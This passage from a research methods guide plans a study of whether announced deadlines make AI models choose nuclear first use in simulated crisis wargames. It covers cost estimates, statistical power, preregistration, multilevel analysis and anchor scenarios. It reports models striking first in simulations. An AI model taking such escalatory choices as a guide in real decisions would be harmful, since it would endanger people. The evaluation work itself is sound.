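This visible text accounts for only a small part of the cost. Payne's procedure has three phases per turn (reflection, forecast and decision), so a 16-turn game takes 48 requests per player. If the average prompt is 4,000 tokens long, each player's input comes to 192,000 tokens per game. Current models also produce hidden reasoning, which suppliers charge for as output. If there are three hidden tokens for each visible one, the output comes to 100,000 tokens per game. The prompt length and the ratio of hidden to visible tokens are both guesses, which the pilot will replace with measurements.

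| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of 480 games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $4,320 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3,320 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $1,330 |

The Claude and GPT prices come from price lists that Anthropic and OpenAI published in autumn 2026. CostBench's *All Google Gemini API Plans & Pricing* gives the Gemini price, which took effect on 1 December. The Claude estimate includes an extra 30% because newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens, according to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*.

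The total is about $9,000, or just over $6 per game, and the pilot adds about $1,200. All three suppliers charge half price for requests that can wait. The team could use this discount by sending one request from each of the 1,440 games in every batch, but if each batch took six hours, the 48 batches would take 12 days. Writing and checking 32 scenarios may well cost more in staff time than the games cost in fees.

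### What to cut first

A team with less money should cut the number of runs first. The table uses the same assumptions as before, with an effect that varies by 12 points between scenarios.

| Design | Games | Approximate fees | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 1,440 | $9,000 | 10 points |
| 2 runs instead of 5 | 576 | $3,600 | 14 points |
| 10 scenarios instead of 24 | 600 | $3,700 | 17 points |
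| 1 run instead of 5 | 288 | $1,800 | 18 points |
| 5 scenarios instead of 24 | 300 | $1,900 | 29 points |

With two runs, each combination meets only two of the five opponents, so the team should rotate the opponents so that each plays the same number of games. The next best way to reduce the number of games is to drop a model, which narrows the claim without weakening the evidence about the remaining models. Dropping one of the roles would halve the number of games but also leave out half of the situations the claim covers.

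A minimum exploratory study could use one model, 12 scenarios, both conditions, both roles and one run, or 48 games in total. With GPT-6 Astra it would cost about $330. It could detect only effects of about 40 percentage points or more, although GPT-5.2's change in Payne's tournament was larger. The team could report, for example, that the model struck first in 17 of 24 deadline games and 6 of 24 control games, and that the difference deserves a larger study. A smaller difference would leave the question open, and the result would not show how other models behave.

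### Registering the plan

Before the main games begin, the team deposits its plan in a public registry that records the date. The plan includes the analysis program, already tested on simulated data, and a digital fingerprint of every scenario. The fingerprints let others confirm later that the team did not change the scenarios, without revealing them in advance.

| Decision | Entry in the plan |
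|---|---|
| Main comparison | First use with and without an announced deadline, averaged over all models and scenarios |
| Number of games | 1,440, with one test at the end |
| Refusal | Ends the game, counts as no first use, and appears separately in the results |
| Failed request | Resend up to five times, then restart from the last saved turn |
| Result that supports the claim | The whole 95% interval is above zero |
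| Result that suggests little or no effect | The whole interval is below 10 points and includes zero |
| Exploratory results | Everything else, including differences between models |

The simplest stopping rule is to play a fixed number of games, but other rules are also acceptable. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding samples until the interval reaches a width chosen in advance, which avoids the bias of stopping when a result becomes significant. A wargame study would have to add scenarios as well as runs, because with 24 scenarios whose effects vary by 12 points, extra runs alone could not narrow the interval below about 5 points either way.

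### Running the games

The team divides the study into five blocks of 288 games, each containing every combination of model, scenario, condition and role once. It finishes one block before starting the next. If the money runs out after three blocks, the team still has a balanced study with three runs per combination. Running out of money is a risk, as budget limits kept *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* from completing its full simulation.

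The program shuffles the order of the games within each block but plays each deadline game at the same time as its control. If a supplier changes a model during the study, the change affects both conditions about equally. Nobody looks at the rates of first use until the last game is over, although someone should check daily for failed requests and suspiciously fast replies.

### The analysis

A *multilevel model* estimates several sources of variation at once. Let *p* be the probability that tested model *m* strikes first in scenario *s*, and let *D* be 1 if the briefing announces a deadline and 0 otherwise. Then

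ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a*ₘ + *u*ₛ + *v*ₘₛ + (*b*ₘ + *w*ₛ)*D*.

Using the log-odds keeps *p* between 0 and 1. The term *a*ₘ is how readily the model strikes first without a deadline, and *u*ₛ is how strongly the scenario tends to provoke first strikes from models in general. The interaction *v*ₘₛ allows for a model that is unusually aggressive in one scenario. The effect of the deadline is the model's average (*b*ₘ) plus an adjustment for the scenario (*w*ₛ). The full version also has terms for role and opponent.

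The statistical model needs no separate term for chance differences between games, because each game contributes a single yes or no, with probability *p* of a yes. If the team analysed individual turns instead, it would have to add an effect for each game.

The model assumes that the scenario terms follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. This produces *partial pooling*, which moves an extreme result from a few games towards the average. Suppose the deadline raises first use by 40 points in one scenario and by 10 on average. With the variances used above, about half of the 30-point excess is probably chance, so the model's estimate for that scenario is about 25 points.

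*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and free software for such analyses, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. The method is Bayesian, so the team must state in advance which values it considers plausible, then update that judgement with the data. The paper recommends the method particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. In this study, each model plays ten games per scenario in each condition. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the same software, compared the method with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. The Bayesian estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is an advantage, but it does not guarantee accuracy, because strong starting assumptions also make estimates stable.

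The team should therefore not copy the starting assumptions from an example. In one analysis, Luettgau and colleagues assume that the standard deviation between domains is probably below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. They had thousands of answers per domain, which easily outweighed this assumption, and the estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. With ten games per scenario, the same assumption would have much more influence. It implies that if the average rate is 50%, nearly all scenarios have rates between 40% and 60%, which is implausible for a set that runs from trade disputes to national survival. A wider assumption is safer, and the team can rerun the analysis with two or three others to see whether the conclusion changes.

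A study that compares two models should calculate an interval for the difference between their rates. Luettgau and colleagues instead suggest checking whether the models' separate intervals overlap, and they treat the models as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. By that rule, a model that strikes in 5 of 10 games (an interval of about 24% to 76%) is equivalent to one that strikes in 150 of 500 (26% to 34%), even though their true rates could differ by 40 points. *Don't Pass@k* likewise accepts a difference only if the intervals do not overlap, which is too strict for paired games because much of the variation between scenarios cancels out.

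To express that difference in percentage points, the team uses the fitted model to predict the rate in every scenario with and without a deadline, then averages the gaps. The conversion matters because the same shift in log-odds that raises a rate from 30% to 40% raises a rate of 90% only to about 93%.

As a much simpler check on the multilevel analysis, the team subtracts the control rate from the deadline rate in each of the 24 scenarios and calculates an ordinary confidence interval for the average difference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a recent guide to small evaluations, uses conventional intervals of this kind while acknowledging the appeal of Bayesian methods. If the two analyses disagree noticeably, the team should report both.

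Suppose the models strike first in 302 of the 720 deadline games (42%) and 216 of the 720 control games (30%). The difference is 12 percentage points, with an interval from about 5 to 19, so the study supports the claim for these three models on average. If the effects for the individual models are 20, 13 and 3 points, the interval for the last runs from roughly −7 to 13, so the team cannot say that deadlines affect every model.

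The report should also state what the interval covers. *New Report* (2026), a summary of guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population they represent. The interval of 5 to 19 covers the wider population of crises, while the interval for these 24 scenarios alone would be about 7 to 17.

### Making later studies comparable

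The study should publish the complete prompts, the program, every raw reply and the number of failures in each condition, so that a later team can tell whether a different result comes from the models, the scenarios or the software. It should also report several outcomes, such as the turn of first nuclear use, the most severe action chosen and the share of games with a nuclear threat. The later team can use the raw replies to calculate escalation scores on its own scale.

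A model name does not always identify one fixed version. Payne lists a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4, but the other two models are listed as "gpt-5.2" and "gemini-3-flash-preview", with no date. OpenAI also offers some names ending in "latest", which it redirects to newer models over time. The team should use dated versions where they exist and record the time of every request. Results may also depend on the model's settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, and results at "low" may not hold at "max".

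Even well-documented studies are hard to compare if everything differs between them. Including a few *anchor scenarios* in every study, with the same briefing, menu, rules and scripted opponents, partly solves this problem. Suppose first use occurs in 30% of games in one study, and in 50% a year later in another study with newer models and new scenarios. If first use is also more common in the newer models' anchor games, the models' behaviour has probably changed. If the anchor rates are the same, the new scenarios are the more likely explanation.

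Each study should also run the four anchor scenarios on one downloadable model that never changes. If that model's rate differs between studies by more than chance would explain, something in the software or settings is different. With 25 runs of each anchor, a study can estimate a model's rate to within about 10 percentage points, and the difference between two studies can be estimated to within about 13. Running the anchors on the three paid models adds 300 games and about $1,900. Four scenarios are far too few to represent crises in general, so the team should analyse them separately from the main 24 scenarios.

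### Retired models and published scenarios

Exact replication is possible only for a short time, because companies retire their models. *AI API Pricing September 2026* reports that Anthropic had retired Claude Sonnet 4, which played in Payne's tournament, about three months earlier, although Anthropic's price list still included it in October. If this is right, nobody can repeat the tournament in full, less than a year after Payne published it. Later researchers can still rescore the saved games, for example by removing threats from the count of nuclear use. They can also play the same scenarios with newer models, but a different result would not show that the original was wrong.

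Publishing scenarios preserves them, but the models being tested may have read them. Payne published every briefing in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's training data extends to 30 April. It may therefore have seen the scenarios and the record of how earlier models played them, though a cutoff date can't prove that a particular paper was in the data. One test is to write a close equivalent of each published scenario, with new names and wording, and have the models play both versions. If a model behaves differently in the two versions but older models do not, exposure is a likely reason.

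Anchors are especially vulnerable because they are useful only if many teams run them unchanged. An independent institute could keep two of the four private and run them on request. The research community could also replace the anchors one at a time. Each study would run the four current anchors and one candidate, and the next study could then replace the oldest anchor with that candidate. Any two successive studies would still share four scenarios.
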